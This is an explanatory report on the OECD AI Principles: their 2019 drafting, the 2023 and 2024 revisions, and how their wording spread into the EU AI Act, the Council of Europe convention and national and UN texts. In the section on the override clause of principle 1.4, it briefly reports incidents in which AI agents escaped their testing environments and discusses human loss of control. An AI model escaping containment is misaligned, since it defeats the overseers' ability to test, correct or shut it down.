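# The OECD AI Principles: the 2019 text, the 2024 revision and their influence on policy

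## How the principles were written and what they ask

The OECD AI Principles are ten non-binding principles for artificial intelligence that governments agreed in May 2019 at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Five of them, the values-based principles, are for everyone who builds, runs or is affected by AI systems. The other five are recommendations to governments on research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international co-operation. All ten are in one short document, the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD revised it in November 2023 and again in May 2024.

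The OECD is a Paris-based forum where officials from 38 mostly wealthy countries compare policies and negotiate common standards. Its members include the United States, Japan, Germany, Mexico and Türkiye, but not China, India or Russia. Ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission sit on its highest body, the Council, which also meets once a year at ministerial level.

### What a Recommendation commits a government to

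For AI, the OECD Council chose a Recommendation, which has no legal force, rather than a Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain. The notes published with the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe it as a political commitment that governments that sign up are expected to do their best to carry out. The OECD calls these governments adherents, and they need not be members. Lawyers call agreed rules of this kind soft law.

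The OECD Council told its digital policy committee to monitor what adherents did and to report back within five years. The text provides no stronger means of enforcement, so a government that signed in 2019 and then did nothing would face no court or fine.

The OECD had some grounds for thinking that non-binding principles could be enough. In its press release, republished as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it cited its older privacy guidelines, which it said underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and its principles of corporate governance. Both are also non-binding. But the OECD chose these examples itself from around 460 legal instruments of all kinds adopted since 1961, and a press release would be unlikely to mention any that governments forgot.

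### Who drafted the text

OECD staff had worked on AI since a forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, a body of government delegates that has since become the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to form a group of experts to scope a set of principles, with a draft Recommendation to follow in 2019. The drafting history in the original edition of the OECD text gives the group four meetings: Paris in September and November 2018, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019, and the World Government Summit in Dubai that February. The group went by the abbreviation AIGO. (Confusingly, the OECD reused the abbreviation in 2022 for a formal committee, the Working Party on AI Governance.)

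The experts' work ended with the Dubai meeting. The committee then drafted the Recommendation from their final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting on 14–15 March. The Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

The OECD lists 55 members of the AIGO expert group. Government delegations supplied 33, including two people from the European Commission. Business had four members through its advisory committee, with IBM and Microsoft among their employers. Trade unions had two, civil society two and the internet's technical community one. The other 13 were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind and researchers from MIT and Harvard. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that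 turned its output into a Recommendation, so the two stages were less separate than the formal sequence suggests.

Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which hosted the Dubai meeting, also took part, although they were not OECD members. China, India and the governments of Africa and South America sent no delegations. None of the six non-members that signed in May 2019 had a delegation in the group. Sixteen of the 36 members, including Italy and Spain, also had none, but members could still work on the draft in the committee.

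Trade unions took part in the discussions and published their demands. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a note by the Trade Union Advisory Committee on the first meeting, called for human command over machines, a right to an explanation, funded help for workers whose tasks change, fairer outcomes through collective bargaining, and obligatory simulation and validation when developers test AI. The adopted text contains weaker versions of the first three: a "capacity for human determination", information that lets people challenge an outcome, and a "fair transition" for workers. It refers to "social dialogue" instead of collective bargaining and makes no test obligatory. Other participants may have wanted the same things, so the overlap can't show what the unions' participation achieved.

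### What counts as an AI system

In 2019, the OECD published the experts' deliberations as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. The paper explains what an AI system is and provides a framework for the stages of its lifecycle, both of which the Recommendation needed before its principles could apply.

The group described an AI system as having three elements, according to the summary in the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*. Sensors collect raw data from the environment. Operational logic interprets the data in light of given objectives and produces a prediction, recommendation or decision. Actuators then change the environment based on that output. Either machines or people can be the sensors and actuators.

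When a company uses software to screen job applicants, for example, the upload form is the sensor, the scoring model is the operational logic, and the actuator is whoever or whatever sends the interview invitations. The software is still part of an AI system if a recruiter reads the ranking and sends the emails by hand, so an employer couldn't exempt itself from the principles by saying that the tool only advises.

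The lifecycle in the 2019 Recommendation has four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The phases often repeat and need not come in order. An "AI actor" in the text is anyone who plays an active part in the lifecycle. Because deployment and operation are phases, the employer that buys the screening tool is an AI actor, as is the firm that built it.

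Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of their definitions to the scoping paper and to one textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They also found that the later definitions had kept an ambiguity about where an AI model ends and the larger AI system begins. In the hiring case, the unclear boundary is between the scoring model and the product built around it, which matters if the two come from different firms.

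### The ten principles

The values-based principles run to about a page. They do not mention hiring, so the examples below are applications of the 2019 wording to the screening company. (The 2024 revision changed some headings and moved some clauses.)

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. People involved with AI should pursue outcomes that are good for people and the planet, such as including underrepresented groups and reducing inequality. Before buying the tool, the company would ask whether it finds good candidates whom recruiters used to overlook, as well as how many hours it saves.
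- 1.2, human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and non-discrimination, and should build in safeguards. Here the company would compare how often the tool rejects women and men, or older and younger applicants, and would give a recruiter the power to overrule it.
- 1.3, transparency and explainability. Applicants should know that software is assessing them. Someone whom it turns down should get a plain account of the factors and logic behind the result, good enough to dispute it.
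- 1.4, robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, and AI actors should keep records and manage risks throughout the lifecycle. Applicants will stuff their CVs with keywords, so the company would test for that. It would also log which data and which version of the model produced each ranking.
- 1.5, accountability. AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, according to their roles. The company could not send every complaint to the software vendor. It chose the tool and set the cut-off score, and it would name someone who answers for both.

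Almost every duty in the principles is qualified. Four of the five principles apply only in a way "consistent with the state of art", and the same four refer to the context. The Recommendation sets no threshold for how large a gap in rejection rates is too large or how detailed an explanation must be. This flexibility made agreement easier and lets one text cover both a hiring tool and a medical scanner. However, two auditors could disagree about whether the same company complies, and nothing in the Recommendation would settle the matter.

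The recommendations to governments are looser still. Under recommendation 2.1, governments should consider long-term public investment in AI research and in open datasets that respect privacy, and should encourage private investment. Under 2.2, they should foster the infrastructure that AI needs and ways of sharing data, such as data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people or organisations that supply it. Under 2.3, which covers regulation, they should let developers try out systems in controlled environments, and should review their existing rules and adapt them "as appropriate" to encourage innovation and competition. It does not call for a new AI law, a licence or a ban. Under 2.4, governments should train people in AI skills and support workers displaced by AI. Under 2.5, they should co-operate across borders, promote shared technical standards and develop internationally comparable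 measures of AI, partly to "assess progress in the implementation of these principles", though the text leaves the method for later.

A government can satisfy much of this by doing what it had already planned to do. For example, most finance ministries in 2019 already thought that AI research might deserve funding.

### The G20 version

Within three weeks, the principles had spread through the G20 to governments that had not signed the OECD text. The G20 then consisted of 19 countries and the European Union. Eight of those countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Japan chaired the G20 in 2019, and trade and digital ministers from every member met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. In the *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (G20, 2019), they committed themselves to a human-centred approach to AI, "guided by"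 G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation. They attached these principles as an annex and described them as non-binding.

The annex, *G20 AI Principles*, reproduces both halves of the OECD text almost word for word. In its opening line, however, the G20 (2019) "supports" the values-based principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a text acknowledges it without committing to it. The ministers thus endorsed the principles, which are mostly about the conduct of companies and other AI actors, but not the recommendations about what governments should do.

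The annex also leaves out the definitions of an AI system and an AI actor, and the instruction to monitor implementation and report on it. The remaining text was easy to support. Although China had no delegation in the expert group and has not signed the Recommendation, it could back a sentence asking AI actors to respect "human rights and democratic values" without accepting any definition or review. Its support shows that the Chinese government found the wording acceptable, but it is very weak evidence about how anyone in China would build or use AI.

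G20 leaders took up the principles at the Osaka summit on 28–29 June. In the *Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (G20, 2019), they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". The next day, the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, thanked them for their "endorsement" (OECD, 2019), a stronger word than the one in the declaration. The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024) also says the leaders endorsed the principles, but the background note to the current edition of the Recommendation says they welcomed them.

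### Who has signed

Adherence to the Recommendation itself has grown slowly, from 42 adherents in May 2019 to 46 by December 2023, according to the OECD report. The 46 were the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Only Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine were new, since Colombia and Costa Rica had already adhered before they joined the OECD. With the European Union, the total was 47 at the time of the May 2024 revision. The OECD's overview page still listed 47 in late November 2026.

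That number is easy to confuse with the membership of the Global Partnership on AI, a separate body that formed a partnership with the OECD in 2024. The Global Partnership has had 46 member countries since February 2026, according to the OECD, including India, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Serbia, none of which was on the 2023 list of adherents. Of the eight G20 countries outside the OECD, only Argentina and Brazil were on that list, and both had signed before the G20 ministers met in Tsukuba.

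## What the 2023 and 2024 revisions changed

The OECD revised the Recommendation twice in six months. On 8 November 2023, the Council replaced the definition of an AI system but kept the 2019 wording of all ten principles (OECD, 2023). The principles changed on 3 May 2024, when ministers adopted the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024). Both revisions were partly a response to generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or video.

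### The definition of an AI system

Both definitions describe an AI system as "machine-based". Almost every other phrase changed:

| Element | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | no mention | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
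| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

In *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, the OECD gave a reason for each edit. The 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives" had become a problem because nobody writes down all the objectives of a large language model. ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people prefer. The OECD's other example is self-driving cars, which engineers program to obey traffic rules that only imply the aim of protecting lives. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that a system whose objectives no human had defined was not an AI system.

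The new phrase about input covers rules as well as data. The OECD explained that people or machines may provide the input, though the definition mentions neither. To "infer" here means to compute an output by passing the input through one or more models, as when a neural network labels the object in a photograph. This meaning is broad, and the definition alone does not settle whether AI includes a points formula that a personnel manager wrote by hand in a spreadsheet to rank applicants. The OECD acknowledged that applying the definition would depend on complex technical considerations, which it left to an *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (OECD, 2024), published on 5 March.

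"Content" is the most noticeable new word in the definition, but it may have had the least effect. The OECD added it to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI, though it regards content as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. On that view, the 2019 definition already covered ChatGPT, which was released three years later. If the hiring tool in the earlier example also writes the rejection letters, the new wording clearly covers them, so no one has to decide whether a letter is a prediction.

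The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real in the sense that an AI system acts on them and receives input from them. The change also brought the text into line with other international processes. The mention of adaptiveness covers systems that keep changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user. The OECD rewrote the rest of that sentence because the old wording could suggest that a single system's autonomy rises and falls, when the drafters meant that autonomy differs between systems.

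OECD members chose to update the definition urgently rather than wait for the five-year review due in 2024. The Council adopted it 23 days after the digital policy committee approved the draft. The OECD gave a strategic reason as well as a technical one: the European Union and Japan were working on AI rules at the time, and a shared definition would reinforce the OECD's "foundational position" in AI governance.

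### Principle 1.4: robustness, security and safety

The 2019 version of principle 1.4 had three paragraphs. The first required systems to work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk. The second covered traceability, which means tracking the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system so that someone can later analyse what it produced. The third covered managing risks at every phase of the lifecycle. In May 2024 the Council added security risks to the first paragraph, moved the other two to principle 1.5 and replaced them with two new clauses.

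Under clause 1.4(b), mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely retire systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". If the hiring tool started to reject nearly every applicant over 50, the employer would need a way to suspend it and carry on recruiting without it.

The drafters were thinking of more than hiring tools. The OECD's report to ministers of April 2024, document C/MIN(2024)17, justifies the clause by the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it describes as a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. The Working Party on AI Governance prepared both the report and the draft revisions, so the report is good evidence of why the clause is there, or at least of the reason the drafters gave ministers.

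Little of that reason appears in clause 1.4(b), which mentions neither loss of control nor humans. The OECD's background note to the Recommendation describes systems that people can override "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words. An automatic cut-off would satisfy its literal wording. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the revision, describes the principles as addressing tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios". That is hard to reconcile with the report to ministers, unless the OECD already considered loss of control a tangible risk in 2024.

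The need to override an AI system is less hypothetical now. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post by three authors, refers to recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. Principle 1.4 applies throughout a system's lifecycle, including testing, so it covers unreleased models. Its override clause uses the word "ensure", which implies that the override has to work. But the clause does not require developers to test the override on an agent that has left its test environment, or to show anyone the result.

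Clause 1.4(c), the other addition, is about information integrity. The Recommendation does not define the term, but the report to ministers explains it as people's ability to obtain accurate, evidence-based and varied information, which convincing synthetic text and video could undermine. Under the clause, mechanisms to support information integrity should be in place "where technically feasible" and should respect freedom of expression. The clause does not assign this work to anyone in particular, whereas the duties in 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 fall explicitly on AI actors. For example, the developer of an image generator could mark its pictures as synthetic, and a social network could label them when users post them, but if neither did so, each could claim that the other was responsible.

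Traceability and risk management moved to principle 1.5, accountability, because the Working Party had concluded that they matter for all five values-based principles, not just safety. In the hiring case, the log helps the company find faults, but the company also needs it to answer a rejected applicant who alleges discrimination. The practical difference is modest because the 2019 paragraph on risk management already covered privacy and bias.

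However, the move affects anyone measuring compliance. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, had sorted the AI rules of several jurisdictions under the five principles, using a list of 74 types of regulatory requirement. When they re-sorted the rules to match the new text, the share under accountability rose by 8 percentage points to 32%, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States, although no government had changed a law. Counts of rules per principle from before May 2024 are therefore comparable with later counts only if the older rules have been re-sorted.

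There are still five values-based principles, numbered 1.1 to 1.5, and five recommendations to governments, but some guidance for businesses treats the new clauses as additional principles. Agent Liability, a compliance website, states that the revision raised the number of principles from five to seven, with a sixth on security against attacks and a seventh on information integrity. Information integrity is one clause of 1.4, and the added reference to security risks in 1.4(a) is a few words long. A company that followed the website's guide would take up adversarial testing and watermarking to satisfy two principles that do not exist, though it might have other good reasons to do both.

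### The other changes

Most of the remaining edits in May 2024 were shorter:

- 1.1 now mentions environmental sustainability by name. The report to ministers gives the energy and water use of AI computing as a reason, and reads the principle as support for energy-efficient designs. The principle itself does not mention energy.
- 1.2 has a longer heading, which names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy. AI actors should now address misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI", again with respect for freedom of expression. "Human agency and oversight" replaces "human determination". The safeguards should also deal with misuse, whether deliberate or not, and with uses outside a system's intended purpose. A manager who took the hiring tool and used it to decide whom to dismiss would be an example.
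- 1.5 gains a reference to responsible business conduct, including co-operation with suppliers and users. The report to ministers mentions hardware providers, investors and rights holders as possible partners. Labour rights and intellectual property rights join the list of risks to manage, the latter because of generative AI. The principle does not settle whether a developer needs permission to train a model on copyrighted work. "Bias" has become "harmful bias".
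- 2.3 now encourages governments to make their AI rules "interoperable", which the report to ministers explains as compatible and able to address common problems. They can keep different laws as long as those laws do not conflict. Governments should also regulate by outcomes, which leaves companies some choice of method.
- Elsewhere in the recommendations to governments, the Council added open science and open-source tools to 2.1, and social protection for displaced workers to 2.4.

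The Council also rewrote the definition of the lifecycle, replacing the four phases of 2019 with seven. The OECD considered the new version clearer but the same in substance. Unlike the old version, however, it mentions adapting existing models to specific tasks. The definition now describes the work of a firm that buys access to a large language model and adapts it to screen CVs.

The changes to principle 1.3, on transparency, strengthen it in some ways and weaken it in others. AI actors should now explain a system's capabilities and limitations, and their plain-language information should cover the sources of the data as well as the factors and logic behind a result. But they need to provide this plain-language information only "where feasible and useful", a condition that was not in the 2019 text. The 2019 text called for plain language so that people could challenge a result, whereas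 the revised text calls for it so that they can understand one. (Giardini and Fritz describe this change the other way round.) A rejected applicant should still receive enough information to dispute the tool's output, but the clause on disputes no longer requires that information to be easy to understand.

### What the new wording requires

All three conditions in the new passages, "as appropriate", "where technically feasible" and "where feasible and useful", leave the judgement to whoever has to comply. "Where technically feasible" becomes more demanding as technology improves, because once a reliable way to mark synthetic text exists, a developer can no longer claim that there is none. "As appropriate" is weaker because it has no comparable test. A company that rehearses the shutdown of its AI agents every week and a company that has never tried its shutdown procedure could both maintain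 that their mechanisms were appropriate.

The report to ministers describes both new clauses of 1.4 without these conditions, referring only to the need for mechanisms to override systems and to bolster information integrity. That may only be because it was summarising, so the omission doesn't show that governments softened the wording during negotiations. But a reader of the report would expect firmer clauses than ministers adopted.

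The revision's publicity also differs from its text. In its press release on the day of adoption, the OECD (2024) presented the revision as a response to "general-purpose and generative AI". General-purpose models are those that can serve many different ends. Neither term appears in the operative text (the definitions, principles and recommendations). The closest references are the word "content" in the definition of an AI system and the phrase about adapting existing models.

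The text also does not single out the most capable models. It sets no threshold of computing power or ability above which developers have extra duties, prescribes no safety test and requires no report to a regulator. The developer of a frontier model and the vendor of a CV scanner have the same duties, adjusted to their roles and context. Developers of advanced AI do report on their risk management under a separate G7 scheme, which the Recommendation does not require them to join. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) puts the number of participating organisations at 31.

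The OECD maintains that general wording makes the principles usable. *Evolving with innovation* argues that flexible, non-binding principles let countries with different cultures and economies carry them out in their own way and at a manageable pace, whereas other frameworks may be more prescriptive or narrower. The history of the text gives this some support. It was drafted before ChatGPT existed, and five years later the OECD could revise it without dropping any of the principles. If the text had included a threshold for computing power, 46 governments and the European Union would have had to agree on a new number each time the technology outgrew the old one.

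The fact that a sentence has lasted is weak evidence that it is useful, though, because it can be too vague to go out of date. The argument about consensus is stronger. Governments that disagree about whether AI needs its own laws could all accept a clause on overriding dangerous systems, but they probably would not all have accepted a mandatory test.

The revised wording may stay in place for some time. The 2019 text required further reports "regularly" after the five-year review. The revised text requires the next report by May 2029 and later ones at least every ten years. Governments can still amend the text sooner, as they did with the definition in 2023.

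## Where the OECD's wording appears in later laws and international texts

Within a year of the November 2023 revision, the OECD's new definition of an AI system had appeared almost word for word in an EU law and an international treaty. The influence of the principles is harder to trace. Many governments have published AI values that look like the OECD's, but most of those values were already in use before the OECD adopted its text.

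### Telling borrowing from resemblance

If a national AI strategy calls for fairness, that is almost no evidence that the strategy drew on the OECD text, because by 2020 many other documents listed similar values. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies, and found transparency in 73, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

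The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft AI Act, traces the preparatory work to a group of 52 experts that the Commission set up in 2018. In April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles, the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements. Each of the OECD's five values-based principles has a rough counterpart among them. Two people from the Commission also sat in the OECD's expert group, so ideas could have passed in either direction before either text came out.

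At least one phrase in the OECD's text may have come from the EU. In 2024 the OECD replaced "human determination" in principle 1.2 with "human agency and oversight", which is the first of the seven requirements.

Distinctive wording is much better evidence of borrowing from the OECD than a shared value. Two teams of drafters could easily both think of fairness, but they are unlikely to independently write "for a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system. Dates matter too, because drafters can only copy a text that already exists, at least in draft. A citation of the OECD shows that the drafters knew its text, but not that they would have written anything different without it.

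### The definition in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a binding law on AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. Its rules on AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition in Article 3(1), so the wording mattered a great deal to companies and governments. The definition changed several times in three years.

In its impact assessment, the European Commission called the precise definition of AI "highly contested", quoted the OECD's 2019 version and proposed to build on it because it was "technology neutral and future proof". The draft law of April 2021 kept the OECD's phrase about human-defined objectives. But it replaced "machine-based system" with "software" and covered only software developed with techniques listed in an annex, as Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021)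 describes. The Commission wanted the list for legal certainty and planned to update it as technology changed.

The annex to the draft AI Act included statistical methods as well as machine learning, which made the draft's definition of AI very broad. In comments collected in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), the Irish government worried that the definition could capture ordinary automated processes. Pingen (2023) reported in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* that by December 2022 the member governments had narrowed it to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

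The European Parliament instead dropped the list of techniques and returned to "machine-based system". According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*, several political groups and sectoral organisations had asked for a definition aligned with the OECD's. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments reached a deal in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its text. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) explains that the negotiators changed Article 3(1) to bring it closer to the work of international organisations, "notably the OECD".

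So the borrowing is documented at both ends of the process. The versions in between are more surprising:

| Text | Kind of system | Objectives | Outputs | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "machine-based" | "human-defined" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual" |
| Commission's draft, April 2021 | "software" made with listed techniques | "human-defined" | content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | those the system interacts with |
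| Parliament's amendment, June 2023 | "machine-based" | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual" |
| OECD, November 2023 | "machine-based" | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual" |
| AI Act, June 2024 | "machine-based" | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual" |

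The word "content" was in the European Commission's draft two and a half years before the OECD adopted it. The member governments' 2022 version already used the verb "infers". The European Parliament's 2023 amendments contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" about five months before the OECD adopted those phrases.

The OECD may have taken these phrases from the EU's drafts, which would fit its explanation that "physical" brought its text into line with other international processes. Or the Parliament may have been working from an early draft of the OECD's revision, which would explain why Agence Europe described a definition without "human-defined objectives" as aligned with the OECD's. Both may be true, since 22 of the 27 EU member states also belong to the OECD and many of the same governments were negotiating both texts. The OECD gave the EU a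 starting point, and their definitions then converged.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12* reproduces, is very close to the OECD's. The two share 29 consecutive words, from "for explicit or implicit objectives" to "physical or virtual environments", which is too long a match to be a coincidence.

The OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. In the rest of the article, the EU moved both ideas into the definition itself. To count as AI under the Act, a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and it "may" also adapt. Recital 12, the official explanation of the article, interprets autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. The change could matter because software with no independence at all would fall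 outside the Act.

The recital also narrows the meaning of the shared words. It excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined "to automatically execute operations", and it describes inference as going beyond basic data processing. The personnel manager's spreadsheet formula, a doubtful case under the OECD's definition, almost certainly does not count as AI under the recital.

It is hard to tell how much software this leaves out. In 2021 the Commission wrote that most AI systems were rule-based, but the recital still covers systems that reason from encoded knowledge, such as a program that applies a specialist's diagnostic rules to a patient's symptoms. The negotiators left the details to the Commission, which published non-binding guidelines in February 2025. The guidelines split the definition into seven elements and exclude, among other things, standard spreadsheet software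 and simple forecasts based on averages.

The OECD had argued that a common definition would make different countries' rules interoperable. The AI Act partly achieves this, since a company can use the same wording everywhere to start its inventory of AI systems. But the company can't assume that a tool the Act doesn't cover is also outside the OECD AI Principles.

### What the AI Act did not take from the OECD

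Most of the AI Act has no equivalent in the OECD text. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans some practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, or using AI to recognise emotions at work (except for safety or medical reasons). High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to the Council's analysis.

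AI systems for recruitment are high-risk under the Act, so the vendor of the hiring tool from the earlier sections has legal duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Several of these are also in the OECD's principles 1.2 to 1.5, but they overlap at least as much with the EU's own ethics guidelines, which the Commission presented as part of the groundwork for the law. It is reasonable to credit the OECD with much of Article 3(1), but there is no good evidence that the vendor's duties came from the OECD.

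The Act also includes the kind of threshold that the OECD left out. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The legislators required the Commission to adjust the number so that it stays current. The EU could do this because it has an executive with delegated powers, which the OECD lacks. The EU has since amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules and add two bans on subjects for which the OECD text sets no rules.

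### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it. Article 2 reproduces both sentences of the OECD's definition, including the one on autonomy and adaptiveness that the EU rearranged. The differences are trivial, such as "may influence" for "can influence". The convention's explanatory report names the OECD's definition of 8 November 2023 as the source.

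The evidence here is clearer than for the AI Act, because the wording, the dates and the drafters' own account are all consistent. The drafters also seem to have used unpublished OECD work. In its April 2024 report to ministers, the OECD stated that the convention used its "proposed revised definition" of the AI lifecycle, which the OECD Council did not adopt until the following month. If so, OECD drafts were circulating among people writing other texts, which makes it slightly more likely that the European Parliament had seen one in 2023.

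The convention's other principles, including equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, are weaker evidence of the OECD's influence. The Council of Europe could have taken them from decades of its own human rights law.

The Council of Europe opened the convention for signature in September 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), an index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaigning research group, counted 41 countries that had endorsed it by April 2025. That number apparently includes all 27 EU states, on whose behalf the EU signed. The signatures do not yet bind anyone, because the treaty enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

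### National texts

The best-documented national use of the OECD's wording is in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST notes that it adapted the framework's definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and an international technical standard. It also quotes the OECD's definition of AI actors. According to the OECD's report, the framework also draws on a later OECD scheme for classifying AI systems.

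In the United Kingdom, the government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for regulators and stated that they built on the OECD's. Four cover topics that are also in the OECD's principles: safety and robustness, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. The fifth, contestability and redress, appears in the OECD text as a clause of principle 1.3. The white paper described AI by two characteristics, autonomy and "adaptivity", rather than using the OECD's definition. Eight months later the OECD added "adaptiveness" to its definition, which may be a coincidence, since the idea was common by then.

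The OECD's report says in one place that the British principles "reflect" the OECD AI Principles, in another that they are "based on" them, and in a third that the white paper "aligns directly with" them. These claims differ, since two texts can be aligned even if neither author has read the other's work. The white paper's own statement supports the strongest claim, "based on", but for most other countries the reader of the report has only the OECD's choice of verb as evidence.

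The report lists Korea, Italy and Türkiye among the countries that used the principles as "foundational pillars" of their AI strategies. It later explains that the governments themselves reported this to the OECD. Their accounts are useful evidence because governments know which documents they consulted, but they also had a reason to please the OECD. The report is most specific about Korea, which it says put the principles into its AI strategy, its ethical standards and its plan for trustworthy AI. It also includes Lithuania in the list, but its detailed passage says only that Lithuania included "some of" the principles.

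Narrower documents may be better evidence of the principles' influence than national strategies, because an official writing guidance on a specific problem has less reason to cite the OECD for show. According to the report, Denmark and Ireland put the principles into guidelines for their public sectors, and Mexico used them as a reference for recommendations on personal data and AI.

A companion document to Canada's proposed AI law cited alignment with the OECD AI Principles, the draft EU AI Act and the NIST framework. The EU and NIST had both borrowed from the OECD, so some OECD wording could have reached Canada by three routes, and it would be a mistake to count all three as separate evidence of influence.

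The OECD concludes that new AI regulation "is aligned or explicitly refers to" its principles or to work based on them. This is hard to dispute because alignment alone is enough, and almost any AI law that mentions safety and transparency is aligned with the principles, whether or not its drafters read them.

### The United Nations texts

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO had 193 member states at the time, including China, India and Russia but not the United States. Like the OECD's Recommendation, UNESCO's is not binding.

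Some of the UNESCO text's vocabulary is close to the OECD's. Both texts have a principle on "transparency and explainability", and both give duties to "AI actors" throughout a system's lifecycle. UNESCO also has a principle on "human oversight and determination", which resembles the "capacity for human determination" in the OECD's 2019 text. The phrase "human determination" is unusual enough to suggest that UNESCO's drafters consulted the OECD text, but the match is two words long, compared with 29 in the AI Act.

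UNESCO also departed from the OECD on important points. It declined to give a single definition of AI, arguing that any definition would have to change with the technology. It also said that no one should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, whereas the OECD text does not rule out any particular use.

The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. The OECD often uses the term "trustworthy AI", but the G7 and the White House had both used the full phrase in 2023, the G7 for its code of conduct on advanced AI and the White House in the title of an executive order. The resolution's long list of lifecycle stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", resembles the OECD's revised lifecycle, but the Assembly adopted it six weeks before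 the OECD adopted its own. China led the second resolution, in July, on helping developing countries to build AI capacity. The OECD's recommendation 2.5 mentions developing countries only as partners in co-operation.

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that asks governments to make their approaches to AI compatible. The OECD had added a similar request to recommendation 2.3 in May, though by then "interoperability" was a standard term among officials working on AI. The Compact's main contribution was two new institutions. It led to a General Assembly resolution in August 2025 that created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments. Neither is modelled on anything in the OECD's ten principles, so comparing the wording is of little use here.

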